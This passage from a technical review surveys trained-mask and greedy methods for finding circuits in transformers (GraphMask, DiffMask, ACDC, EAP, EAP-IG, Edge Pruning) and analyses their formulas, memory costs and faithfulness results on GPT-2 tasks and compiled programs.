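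Circuit masks for transformers usually fall between these two designs. They have one fixed gate per edge for a whole set of prompts, so a shortcut helps only if it works on most of them. How much protection this gives depends on the prompts. If black outnumbered blue in every example, even a fixed mask could leave out the blue edges without causing any errors.

### What the retained edges showed

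Nobody knows in advance which edges a real network needs, so Schlichtkrull and colleagues had to check their masks in other ways. The first real network they tested was a question-answering model with three graph layers. Its nodes are mentions of people, places and other entities in a set of documents. Edges join mentions that have the same wording, occur in the same document or refer to the same thing, and a fourth type joins all remaining pairs. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, and accuracy fell by 0.4%.

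About half of the edges kept by the shared predictor were in the bottom layer. With gates fitted to each example, 0.4% of the kept edges were in the bottom layer and 91.0% were in the top one. Removing the bottom layer completely lowered accuracy by 26%, while removing the top one lowered it by about 7%. Hindsight bias had therefore distorted the per-example masks on a real network too. The shared predictor was also fairly stable, since masks from five random seeds had an agreement of 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

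GraphMask kept some of the edges between mentions of the same thing, although the network's designers had found that removing them hardly mattered. Only 2.3% of those it kept duplicated an edge between mentions with the same wording, compared with 32.4% in the full dataset, so the network apparently uses them for the harder cases, where the wording differs. All the kept edges together connected the entity in the question to the predicted answer in 72.1% of cases, and to the average candidate in 69.2%. The graph layers therefore seem to gather evidence about all the candidates, and a later part of the network chooses among them.

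The other case was semantic role labelling, the task of finding who did what to whom in a sentence. In a model that combined a recurrent network with one graph layer, GraphMask removed 96% of the messages and lowered the F1 score by 0.62 points. Among the edges it kept, subject and object relations mattered most for verbs, while noun modifiers dominated for nouns. Several frequent grammatical relations were never needed.

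This network already had a gate on every message, learned during its original training, but a low gate value did not reliably mean that a message was unimportant. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues dropped the 42% of messages with the lowest gate values, the F1 score fell by 16.1 points. The built-in gates scale messages up and down, and nothing in training pushed them to close on messages the network could do without. A gate's value indicates importance only if training has penalized keeping the gate open.

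### From input tokens to weights and heads

A few months before GraphMask, the same group applied trained masks to the input tokens of transformers in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020). Their method, DiffMask, attaches a small classifier to each layer, which uses the hidden states up to that layer to predict whether to keep each token. A token's gate is the product of the classifiers' outputs up to that layer, so a single zero removes the token. DiffMask then replaces the removed tokens with a trained baseline and reruns the whole model to check whether the output changes.

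Because its classifiers sit at different depths, DiffMask shows how many layers a model needs before it has enough information to discard a token. In a test where the model had to compare the number of 8s and 1s in a string of digits, the classifier at the embedding layer could discard nothing. After the layer that combines the digits with the question, everything except the 8s and 1s could be discarded. In a 24-layer question-answering model, one misleading hotel name could be discarded only after 13 to 16 layers. The masks show the depth at which a token is no longer needed, but they don't identify the heads or MLP blocks responsible.

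De Cao and colleagues also compared gradient methods on a small sentiment classifier, for which they could compute the smallest sufficient set of words in each sentence exactly. Hard concrete gates found an optimal set in 32.67% of sentences, and REINFORCE with a standard noise-reduction technique did so in 8.83%. This favours hard concrete gates, but their masks were still suboptimal for about two-thirds of the sentences, and searching over a transformer's edges is a far larger problem.

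Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, moved the gates inside the model. They wanted to improve on probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier on a model's internal vectors to see whether they contain some property, such as each word's part of speech. A successful classifier may have found the property in the vectors or learned the task by itself. To limit how much the probe can learn, subnetwork probing freezes the language model BERT, trains hard concrete gates on its weights or neurons together with a simple output layer, and checks whether some subnetwork already does the task.

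Cao and colleagues repeated the search on models with random weights to see how much the probes could learn by themselves. A good probe should do well on the trained model and badly on the random ones. The table compares neuron masks with an MLP probe with one hidden layer.

| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained embeddings | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Mask | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
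| Part of speech | MLP | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Dependency parsing | Mask | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Dependency parsing | MLP | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Named entities | Mask | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Named entities | MLP | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

The masks did better on the trained model in all three tasks. The claim that they learn less by themselves has weaker support. It clearly holds for named entities when all the weights are random, but on part-of-speech tagging the mask beat the MLP on both random models. A mask also scored 71.53 on a network that had learned nothing, which shows that choosing which neurons to keep, with some help from the output layer, is a form of learning.

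Even a mask of 72 bits, with one gate for each of BERT's square weight matrices, was enough for high accuracy on tagging and parsing. The surviving weights also showed roughly which layers each task relied on. Those for part-of-speech tagging were concentrated in lower layers than those for parsing, and those for named entities in higher layers. In the model with random layers, the surviving weights were spread evenly. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) still uses the method, training the same gates with the same penalty and rounding them at a threshold.

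In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás and colleagues used masks on individual weights to study whether networks are modular. If a network has separate parts for separate functions, masks trained for two functions should keep different weights. If it reuses a part, masks trained for two uses of the same function should overlap. They concluded that common networks often don't reuse parts.

By 2023, researchers were also using masks to find the components that perform one step of a longer computation. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023), Davies, Nadeau and colleagues looked for the components that fetch a variable's value. Suppose a model is given the invented prompt "a = 3, b = 5, a + b =" and a second prompt in which a is 7. If a mask selects the components that carry the value of a, copying their outputs from the second run into the first should change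 the answer from 8 to 12. If the second prompt instead asks for a − b, copying the same components' outputs should change nothing, because fetching the values does not depend on the operation.

Training with both requirements selected nine attention heads and one MLP block, mostly in the middle of the model. The result held for an operation absent from the training prompts. With only the first requirement, the mask selected a group of late MLP blocks, and copying these changed the answer in both tests. These blocks probably carry the result of the calculation, which would explain why they passed the first test without fetching values. Like a per-example mask in the colour-counting task, this mask met its objective in a way its designers did not intend, and the second requirement ruled that out. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) later studied a transformer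 trained on symbolic programs and described the model's residual stream as working like an addressable memory for such values.

None of these transformer masks covered connections between components. Two other methods did reach individual edges in 2023, and neither trained a mask.

### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated the procedure that researchers had been following by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (for Automatic Circuit Discovery), works backwards from the output of the model:

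1. Start with the full graph and visit the nodes in order from the output to the input.
2. For each edge into the current node, replace its value with the value from the altered prompt.
3. Compute the KL divergence from the full model. If it has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

In symbols, with G for the model and H for the current subgraph, the algorithm removes edge e if

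D(G ‖ H without e) − D(G ‖ H) < τ.

A larger τ gives a smaller circuit. The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total damage.

On the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. On IOI, one run kept nine heads, all among the 26 in the hand-found circuit. The run missed the heads that make the right answer less likely. A run with a much lower threshold recovered them, but its 443 edges also involved many heads that the manual study had not reported.

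The algorithm is greedy, so its result can depend on the order of the tests. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer to show one consequence. Two heads each output 1, and an MLP computes

1 − max(0, 1 − x − y),

where x and y are the heads' outputs. This is 1 if either head is active and 0 if neither is, which makes it an OR gate. Removing one head changes nothing, so ACDC drops the first one it tests and must then keep the other. Subnetwork probing also found only one of the two. No better search would fix this, because a circuit with one head really is the smallest that gives the right output. As in the colour-counting task, the smallest sufficient set of parts is not the set that the model uses.

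ACDC is also slow because every test requires another run of the model. The IOI search took eight minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip, with 50 prompts and only one input per head. Larger searches sometimes took several hours.

### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these repeated runs with an estimate from gradients. Suppose that an edge carries the value e on the original prompt and e′ on the altered one. If the loss L were a straight line between the two, its change would equal its slope at e times the distance:

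score = (e′ − e) · (gradient of L with respect to e).

The dot is the inner product of two vectors. All the edges into a node add to the same input, so they share one gradient, and one backward pass computes the gradients for every node. Edge attribution patching (EAP) therefore scores the whole graph with two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. It then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. Syed and colleagues overstate the contrast with ACDC when they describe the compute it needs as exponential in the number of nodes. ACDC tests each edge once, so its compute grows with the number of edges, or roughly with the square of the number of nodes, which is still too much for a large model.

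EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. This was surprising because EAP is a crude approximation of the tests that ACDC performs. On the smallest of the three models, the estimated scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Running ACDC on the edges that survived EAP improved the result further, which suggests that EAP is better at discarding unimportant edges than at ranking important ones.

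The approximation fails completely where the loss is flat. The KL divergence from the intact model is at its minimum before any ablation, so every gradient there is zero. EAP therefore can't use KL divergence, the measure that Conmy and colleagues recommend. With other losses, the gradient can still be zero for a single edge. For example, if an edge's value e is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, and the loss is max(0, 1 − e), ablating the edge raises the loss from 0 to 1, but EAP gives the edge a score of zero because the slope at e = 2 is zero.

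Hanna and colleagues addressed this with integrated gradients, which average the slope over several points between the altered prompt and the original. For a score with m steps, the formula becomes

score = (e′ − e) · (1/m) Σ (gradient of L at step k), for k = 1 to m.

With five steps, the example above has slopes of −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0 at e = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Their average is −0.4, and multiplying by e′ − e = −2 gives 0.8, which is close to the true change of 1. EAP-IG itself blends the token embeddings of the two prompts and runs the model on each blend, so each step gives gradients for all the edges at once. Hanna and colleagues found five steps sufficient. The gradient of the KL divergence is not zero on the blended inputs, so EAP-IG can use that measure too.

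EAP and EAP-IG were compared by faithfulness on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the embedding to the first MLP block too low, and many of the heads it selected had no connection to the input. Removing the disconnected parts left nothing of its 100- and 200-edge circuits. EAP-IG avoided this failure and was at least as faithful as EAP on every task. But on IOI, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 of the model's logit difference, while circuits based on the true effect of ablating each edge soon passed 0.8. EAP-IG later became a standard baseline for trained masks in benchmarks.

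### Was ACDC's comparison with node masks fair?

Subnetwork probing was the first trained-mask method compared with ACDC. Conmy and colleagues changed it in three ways so that it would search for circuits. They left out the probe's output layer, trained the mask to match the model's own output instead of correct labels, and replaced masked components with their values on altered prompts instead of zeros. The mask still covered only nodes, so to get a set of edges they counted every edge between two nodes that the mask kept.

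They then varied ACDC's threshold and the mask's penalty strength, and scored how well the resulting circuits agreed with the hand-found ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). To IOI and Greater-Than they added the Docstring task, in which a small model completes Python documentation. The table gives the edge and node scores with values from altered prompts. "Task metric" means a measure such as the logit difference.

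| Task | Trained or tested with | ACDC, edges | Mask, edges | ACDC, nodes | Mask, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.880 | 0.842 |
| IOI | task metric | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.777 | 0.797 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.890 | 0.827 |
| Greater-Than | task metric | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.766 | 0.811 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.950 | 0.928 |
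| Docstring | task metric | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 0.941 |

Scoring by edges puts the node mask at a disadvantage, because even a mask that selects exactly the right nodes includes all the unnecessary edges between them. In the Docstring model, keeping eight hand-picked heads with all their connections leaves 464 edges, while the circuit found by hand has 37. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that node scores are fairer to masks on nodes.

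But this disadvantage doesn't explain ACDC's lead. With KL divergence, ACDC was ahead on all three tasks even when only nodes were scored, and on Greater-Than its lead was larger than on edges. With the task metrics, the mask had the better node score on all three tasks, though only negligibly on Docstring. The mask was also far less sensitive to the choice of measure. On Greater-Than, switching from KL divergence to the task metric hardly changed the mask's edge score, while ACDC's fell from 0.853 to below chance. With zeros instead of altered prompts, the mask fell below chance on all three tasks under KL divergence. So the result depends on the settings, and the table does not establish that greedy search is better than training.

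The reference circuits are a further weakness. Researchers had found them largely by patching components or connections one at a time, much as ACDC does, which may favour ACDC. Conmy and colleagues also warn that these circuits probably include unnecessary edges and lack some important ones. Even with a perfect reference, it would be unclear what overlap implies about a circuit's performance. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits for two tasks, naming a thing's category and naming a capital's country. Of all the nodes in either circuit, 58% were in both. The category circuit recovered 0.61 of the performance on capitals, but the capital circuit recovered only 0.20 of the performance on categories.

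Conmy and colleagues also ran a test that needed no reference circuit. They shuffled the weights of a small model, which destroyed its behaviour, and used each method to search for a subgraph that imitated the original model. A trustworthy method should fail. Subnetwork probing had some success, clearly when removed activations were replaced with zeros and less so when they were replaced with activations from altered prompts. They concluded that it is somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist. Cao and colleagues' results on random networks suggest a similar problem. Training a mask can find useful combinations of gates that a greedy search would miss, but it can also produce behaviour that the model never had.

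The comparison did not show how well a trained mask would perform if its gates covered the edges themselves. In an appendix, Conmy and colleagues mention an edge-based version of subnetwork probing as a possible alternative to ACDC's slow search, but did not build one.

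## Edge Pruning: masks on every connection of a transformer, 2024

Bhaskar and colleagues built the edge-based method missing from this comparison, Edge Pruning. They freeze the language model's weights and train one hard concrete gate per edge, or 32,491 gates for GPT-2 small. The loss is the KL divergence between the full model's output and the gated model's, plus the Lagrangian term of Wang and colleagues, which drives the share of closed gates towards a target. These parts all came from pruning research. The new difficulty was running a transformer in which any connection can be open, closed or partly open.

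### A separate sum for every component

Each training step needs two runs. The intact model first processes the altered prompts, and the program saves every component's output. The gated model then processes the original prompts. If yⱼ is the output of component j in the gated run, ỹⱼ its saved output and zⱼᵢ the gate on the edge from j to i, then component i computes

yᵢ = fᵢ( Σ [ zⱼᵢ · yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) · ỹⱼ ] ), summed over all components j before i.

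This is the usual formula for ablating edges, except that the gates can take any value from 0 to 1 during training.

A made-up model with three nodes illustrates what this requires. It has an embedding, a head that reads the embedding, and an MLP block that reads both. Every vector is a single number, and the head doubles its input. The embedding is 4 on the original prompt and 1 on the altered one, so the head's saved output from the altered prompt is 2.

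| Gate: embedding to head | Gate: embedding to MLP | Gate: head to MLP | Head reads | Head outputs | MLP reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 1 + 5 = 6 |

This is the full model run on the original prompt when all gates are open, and on the altered prompt when all gates are closed. When only the edge from the embedding to the MLP is closed, the head receives 4 from the embedding and the MLP receives 1. An ordinary transformer can't do this because it keeps only a running total, which contains a single version of the embedding. Edge Pruning therefore keeps every component's output in a list and computes a new weighted sum from this list for each input of each component. Bhaskar and colleagues call the list a disentangled residual stream,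 a term from earlier work by Friedman, Wettig and Chen.

If the edge from the embedding to the head is closed, the head computes exactly what it computed on the altered prompt, so its edge to the MLP carries a 2 whether that edge's gate is open or closed. An edge can therefore be part of a circuit and have no effect. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), which uses the same kind of mask to study how transformers recall items from their context, points out that the procedure does not require the kept edges to form a path from the input to the output. Only the sparsity penalty discourages keeping edges that have no effect, and a reported edge count may include some of them.

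The half-open gate in the bottom row gives the MLP an input of 6. Rounding that gate up changes the input to 9 and rounding it down changes it to 3, so neither possible circuit behaves like the soft version.

The same formula also gives the gradient for each gate. If gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the input of component i, the slope with respect to the gate is

(yⱼ − ỹⱼ) · gᵢ.

Apart from its sign, this is the score that edge attribution patching (EAP) gives the edge. EAP computes it once, in the intact model, while Edge Pruning recomputes it at every step with the other gates in their current state. In the example, yⱼ − ỹⱼ for the edge from the head to the MLP is 8 − 2 = 6 while the head's own input is open, and 0 once that input is closed. Closing a gate upstream can therefore make an edge useless during training, and a score computed only once does not reflect this change.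 EAP could not use KL divergence because its slope is zero in the intact model. The random gates help avoid this problem because some are always partly closed during training, so the gated model is never quite the intact one.

### Where the memory goes

The gates take up almost no memory, about 0.13 megabytes for GPT-2 small, but the separate sums take up much more. An ordinary GPT-2 small reads the residual stream 25 times, once per attention layer, once per MLP block and once at the output. With a gate on every edge, it reads 445 different sums, because each of the 144 heads has separate sums for its queries, keys and values. Training has to store all of them until the backward pass, since each goes through its own layer normalisation.

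Bhaskar and colleagues used batches of 32 prompts with 64 tokens each. At four bytes per number, 445 sums of this size take 2.8 gigabytes, compared with 0.16 gigabytes for the ordinary 25. The two lists of 157 outputs, one for the original prompts and one for the altered prompts, add 2.0 gigabytes. Storing each gated contribution separately before adding them up would take about 204 gigabytes. The experiments ran on single GPUs with 80 gigabytes, so they cannot have worked this way. Matrix multiplication computes the weighted sums without storing their terms.

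Implementation details matter even more for larger models, because the number of edges grows with the square of both the number of layers and the number of heads per layer. Doubling both gives about 16 times as many edges. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, report that memory grows at this rate in DiscoGP, a related method that gates weights as well as edges. With edge gates on, even the small language model Llama3.2-1B did not fit on a 24-gigabyte GPU. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, gate nodes instead, which removes the need for separate sums, and report using 3 to 11 times less GPU memory than earlier methods. Edge Pruning can run across many GPUs, and its largest runs, on the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama-13B, used 32.

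### The training recipe

Many of the method's settings are responses to training problems. The most serious was that edge gates alone tended to get stuck at low sparsity. Bhaskar and colleagues solved this by adding a gate to each node and multiplying it by the gates on the edges that leave the node:

effective gate on an edge = (edge's own gate) · (gate of the node it comes from).

A closed node gate removes all the node's outgoing edges together, which is 409 edges for a head in GPT-2 small's lowest layer but only 2 for a head in the top layer. The paper says that node gates let training eliminate many edges quickly, but it doesn't examine why edge gates stalled. One plausible reason, which also applied to layer gates in CoFi, is that the model practically never runs with a whole low-level head removed when each edge is gated separately. If all 409 edges of such a head have log α = −3,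 each gate is non-zero in about 20% of draws, so at any step about 81 of the edges still carry part of the head's signal.

Node gates may also make mistakes harder to undo. While a node's gate is exactly 0, the KL divergence passes no gradient to the gates on its outgoing edges, but the sparsity penalty still pushes them closed. If the node's gate reopens, few of those edges may still be open.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the penalty also applied to the node gates. According to the main text, it covered only edges in the GPT-2 experiments, which is safe because node gates can only remove further edges. But the appendix lists target node sparsities of 0.68 to 0.72 for the same experiments, which would have no effect without a penalty on the node gates. Anyone reproducing the results would have to try both versions.

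The target sparsity starts at 0 and rises linearly over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps, the same precaution that Wang and colleagues took. Runs usually end slightly below their target. Twelve runs on the IOI task with a target of 97.5% ended between about 97.2% and 97.5%. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore recommend a target above 100%, which no circuit can reach, to get very sparse circuits, and used values up to 110%.

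The Lagrangian term explains why an impossible sparsity target can be useful. The penalty depends on the share of edges removed, so removing one edge changes it only slightly. If the penalty falls at a rate of 325 per unit of sparsity, for instance, removing one of the 32,491 edges lowers it by about 0.01, and an edge is worth keeping if removing it would raise the KL divergence by more than that. With an ordinary target, the multipliers stop rising once the sparsity reaches it. A target that climbs to 1.1 passes 1 at about step 2,273, after which the sparsity is always too low and both multipliers keep rising. The run then ends when it runs out of steps rather than when the loss and the penalty balance, so the size of its circuit depends partly on how long it trains.

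The learning rates are very high, at 0.8 for both the gates and the multipliers. Adam, the optimiser used in all the runs, rescales gradients so that a number with a steady gradient moves by roughly the learning rate at each step. At 0.8, log α can fall from 3 (gate almost certainly open) to −3 (almost certainly closed) in eight steps. This rate would ruin a network's weights, but here the weights are frozen, and each log α must change by several units to settle whether its gate is open or closed. The large steps also let a run of misleading draws close a useful gate quickly.

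Edge Pruning turns off dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training, because dropout made the optimisation noisy. The gates already add noise, and with dropout the gated model would differ from the full model even with every gate open.

At the end of training, the method averages all the gate values and uses the result as the share of edges to keep. A binary search then finds a threshold that keeps this share. Suppose five gates have the values 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so two of the five edges should be kept, and any threshold between 0.3 and 0.6 works. A researcher who wants a circuit of a different size can choose another threshold without retraining.

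Like Wang and colleagues' ranking, this rule sets the circuit's size but not its behaviour. Most thresholds fell between 0.2 and 0.8. This variation suggests that some gates finished between 0 and 1, since otherwise the search could have stopped at 0.5 each time. The tests below completely replace every edge outside the circuit, so their scores include any damage from rounding the gates.

The settings also needed adjusting from one problem to another. The table compares the settings for GPT-2 small with those for two tiny transformers compiled from the programs xproportion and reverse.

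| Setting | GPT-2 small | xproportion | reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 3,000 | 720 | 6,000 |
| Steps during which the target rises | 2,500 | 640 | 5,900 |
| Target edge sparsity | up to 1.1 | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| Target node sparsity | 0.68–0.72 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate for gates | 0.8 (1 for one task) | 1 | 0.03 |
| Learning rate for multipliers | 0.8 (1 for one task) | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

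The reverse program was hard to regularise, and early runs easily removed too few or too many edges. Lengthening the training to 6,000 steps, with the target rising almost to the end, fixed the problem. On both programs, Bhaskar and colleagues also set λ₁, the multiplier of the linear term, to zero and trained only λ₂. In the GPT-2 runs, λ₁ keeps the sparsity from trailing the moving target by a constant amount, because the momentum of λ₁ carries the sparsity past the target.

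### A discrepancy in the gate formula

The formula that the paper gives for its gates differs from the standard hard concrete gate. Before the usual stretching and clipping, it reads

s = sigmoid( (2/3) · (ln u − ln(1 − u)) + log α ).

Louizos and colleagues divide both the noise and log α by a temperature of 2/3, which multiplies them by 1.5. The printed version multiplies the noise by 2/3 and leaves log α unchanged, so its noise is less than half as large. The table shows how often each version gives a gate of exactly zero.

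| log α | Exactly 0, as printed | Exactly 0, Louizos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 16.8% |
| −2 | 35.5% | 59.9% |
| −3 | 71.2% | 80.2% |
| −5 | 98.0% | 96.8% |

At log α = 0, draws from the printed gate cluster around 0.5, while draws from the standard gate tend to fall near 0 or 1. With the printed version, a gate that stayed near log α = 0 would be partly open for most of training, and the model would seldom run without the edge. The two versions behave almost the same once a gate is firmly closed. With a learning rate of 0.8, a gate can cross the middle range in a few steps, so the final circuits may not depend much on which version the program used.

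A misprint is the most likely explanation. The conference version of the paper also omits the logarithms, printing u/(1 − u) instead of ln u − ln(1 − u). This ratio is never negative, so the noise could only push gates open. A later version restores the logarithms but keeps the 2/3 in the same place. Haider and colleagues print the standard formula for their own gates, and Captum, an open-source library for interpreting neural networks, also divides the sum of the noise and log α by the temperature. The gate that produced the results of Bhaskar and colleagues is the one in their released code, which may differ from the printed formula.

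The difference matters when reimplementing the method from the paper, because the penalty has to match the gate. With the printed gate, the probability of a non-zero value is sigmoid(1.5 · log α + 3.597). At log α = −2 this is 64%, while the standard expected-L0 formula gives 40%. Combining the printed gate with the standard penalty would therefore overestimate sparsity during training.

### Tests on GPT-2 small

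Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on four tasks. They used separate training, validation and test prompts for each task, with as many for validation as for training. Earlier studies had usually tested circuits on the same prompts they used to find them.

| Task | What the model must do | Training prompts | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI-t1 | IOI with one sentence template | 50 | 50 |
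| IOI | IOI with 30 templates | 200 | 36,084 |
| Greater-Than | complete a year with a later one | 150 | 12,240 |
| Gendered pronoun | follow "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" | 150 | 378 |

Testing on separate prompts can help detect whether a mask has overfitted its training examples, which is a risk with 32,491 gates and 200 training prompts. It doesn't show that a circuit works on new kinds of sentences, because each task's training and test prompts come from the same pool of templates.

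The paper creates each altered prompt by refilling a template's blank with the value from another random example. On IOI this changes the names, so the circuit probably has to carry the names themselves. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of Hanna and colleagues.

On IOI-t1 and the pronoun task, Edge Pruning's circuits were about as faithful as those from the other methods at moderate sparsity and slightly more faithful at high sparsity. On Greater-Than and the 30-template version of IOI, they were much more faithful. Its IOI circuit with about 390 edges (98.8% sparsity) was as faithful as ACDC's with about 1,040 edges (96.8% sparsity). Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that using one template, or a choice between only "he" and "she", makes a task simple enough for greedy tests and linear estimates to work well.

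The clearest numbers are for IOI circuits that all have about 96.6% sparsity, which leaves roughly 1,100 edges. The table gives each circuit's KL divergence from the full model and the running time on one H100 GPU.

| Method | 200 prompts: KL | Seconds | 400 prompts: KL | Seconds | 100,000 prompts: KL | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 | 0.88 | 40,759 | not run | not run |
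| EAP | 3.47 | 21 | 3.66 | 43 | 3.78 | 12,260 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 | 0.22 | 2,931 | 0.20 | 3,042 |

If the full model gave the right name a probability of 1, Edge Pruning's KL divergence of 0.25 would mean that its circuit typically gave that name a probability of 0.78. ACDC's 0.92 would correspond to 0.40, and EAP's 3.47 to 0.03. A circuit that picked between the two names at random would have a KL divergence of 0.69, so ACDC's circuit is worse than a random pick, and EAP's has largely stopped predicting either name. Edge Pruning's circuit performs the task but still differs noticeably from the model.

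Edge Pruning took 46 minutes to reach this accuracy, while EAP ran in 21 seconds and ACDC took more than five hours. At the same rate per prompt, ACDC would need nearly four months for 100,000 prompts. Edge Pruning's running time barely changes with the number of prompts because it always takes 3,000 steps of 32 prompts each. It therefore uses each prompt about 480 times in a set of 200, but at most about once in a set of 100,000.

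Edge Pruning is four times as fast as EAP on 100,000 prompts, but this overstates Edge Pruning's advantage. EAP's score did not improve with more data, so there is no reason to run it on so many prompts. It is more useful to compare EAP's best result, which took 21 seconds, with Edge Pruning's far more faithful circuit, which takes 46 minutes. A larger dataset also helped Edge Pruning only modestly, lowering the KL divergence from 0.25 to 0.20. More examples might help more on tasks with more varied prompts.

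Edge Pruning is trained to minimise KL divergence, so it could be expected to do well on that measure. But its circuits also had a better logit difference on the three tasks with names or pronouns, and a better probability difference on Greater-Than. Probability difference is the probability of correct years minus that of incorrect ones, and a circuit can inflate it by always answering 99. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only the ten years on either side of the correct cut-off, and Edge Pruning still did better.

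The paper does not compare Edge Pruning with EAP-IG, a more accurate version of EAP that appeared at about the same time, so the results do not show how trained masks compare with the best attribution scores of 2024. It also leaves out node masks, citing Conmy and colleagues as having found them much worse than ACDC, but the difference in that study was fairly small and depended on the measure. Without a node mask trained on the same prompts, we cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from gating edges and how much from training the gates together.

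Edge Pruning's more faithful circuits don't consistently match the circuits researchers found by hand better than ACDC's do. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Edge Pruning scored 0.826 on the heads of the IOI circuit, and ACDC scored 0.811. On the nodes of the Greater-Than circuit, Edge Pruning scored 0.925 and ACDC scored 0.960. Bhaskar and colleagues, like Hanna and colleagues, consider faithfulness the better test.

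Haider and colleagues later reran Edge Pruning independently on three of the tasks and compared its KL divergence with EAP's. Edge Pruning scored 0.169 against 2.447 on IOI, 0.070 against 0.148 on the pronoun task, and 0.044 against 0.086 on Greater-Than. Its circuits kept 82 of the 144 heads on IOI, 40 on the pronoun task and 36 on Greater-Than, along with all 12 MLP blocks on every task. A circuit with only a few per cent of a model's edges can therefore involve most of its components, and a researcher who wants to understand the circuit has to work out what all of them do.

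Much smaller circuits are possible, but they are less faithful. Bhaskar and colleagues diagrammed two that were sparse enough to fit on a page. The table compares these two with typical circuits from the paper's longer series of runs on the same tasks.

| Task | Sparsity | Edges kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | about 98.9% | about 370 | about 0.04 |
| Greater-Than | 99.77% | about 75 | 0.40 |
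| Gendered pronoun | about 96.8% | about 1,040 | about 0.06 |
| Gendered pronoun | 99.79% | about 68 | 0.49 |

The small pronoun circuit has an accuracy of only 55%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing between "he" and "she". On these two tasks, the circuits small enough to draw miss much of the model's behaviour, and those that reproduce it well have hundreds of edges.

### Two compiled programs

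Nobody knows the true circuit for any of these GPT-2 tasks, so Bhaskar and colleagues also tested the method on two transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into network weights. The correct edges in these transformers are known in advance. The xproportion program outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x, and the reverse program outputs a list in reverse order. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits with no missing or extra edges, and each run took less than five minutes.

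The known circuit for reverse includes edges into the values of one attention head in the lowest layer and edges out of that head, but no edges into its queries or keys. The head's attention pattern therefore doesn't depend on its input, and the head only passes information along. A mask on whole heads would keep or remove the head without revealing this.

Exact recovery shows that the gates, the node masks and the rounding can together find the correct circuit when one exists. An error in any of them would probably have misplaced an edge. But ACDC had already recovered both programs perfectly in Conmy and colleagues' tests, so the programs cannot show that training the gates finds better circuits than greedy search. They are also very small. The xproportion model has only 32 edges if its two layers have one head each and the token and position embeddings count as separate sources.

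The tests are also easier than the GPT-2 experiments because they use zero ablation, which suits these programs because a compiled network can represent missing information as zero. The GPT-2 experiments use altered prompts instead, and ACDC did badly with altered prompts on these same programs. Success with zero ablation doesn't show that the method finds the right edges with altered prompts.

Choosing the target sparsities is another difficulty. The edge targets were 0.92 for one program and 1.02 for the other, and the node targets were 0.4 and 0.1. Anyone tuning these settings on a compiled program can compare the result with the known circuit, but GPT-2 has no known circuit to compare with. Bhaskar and colleagues do not offer a rule for choosing the sparsity at which a mask has removed everything unnecessary and nothing else. The perfect scores show that some settings give the right circuit,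 but a researcher with a new task still has to find them.

A compiler gives each step of a program its own place in the network. Trained models often have several components that can do the same job, like the two heads in Conmy and colleagues' OR-gate example. Success on compiled programs without such duplicates therefore doesn't show whether the mask would keep the components that a trained model actually uses.

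## Other ways to train the masks, and cheaper ones, from 2024

Edge Pruning combines hard concrete gates, replacement values from altered prompts, and a separate sum for every input of every component. Other researchers have tried changing each of these. Li and Janson, working at the same time as Bhaskar and colleagues, replaced the gates and the altered prompts.

### Uniform gradient sampling

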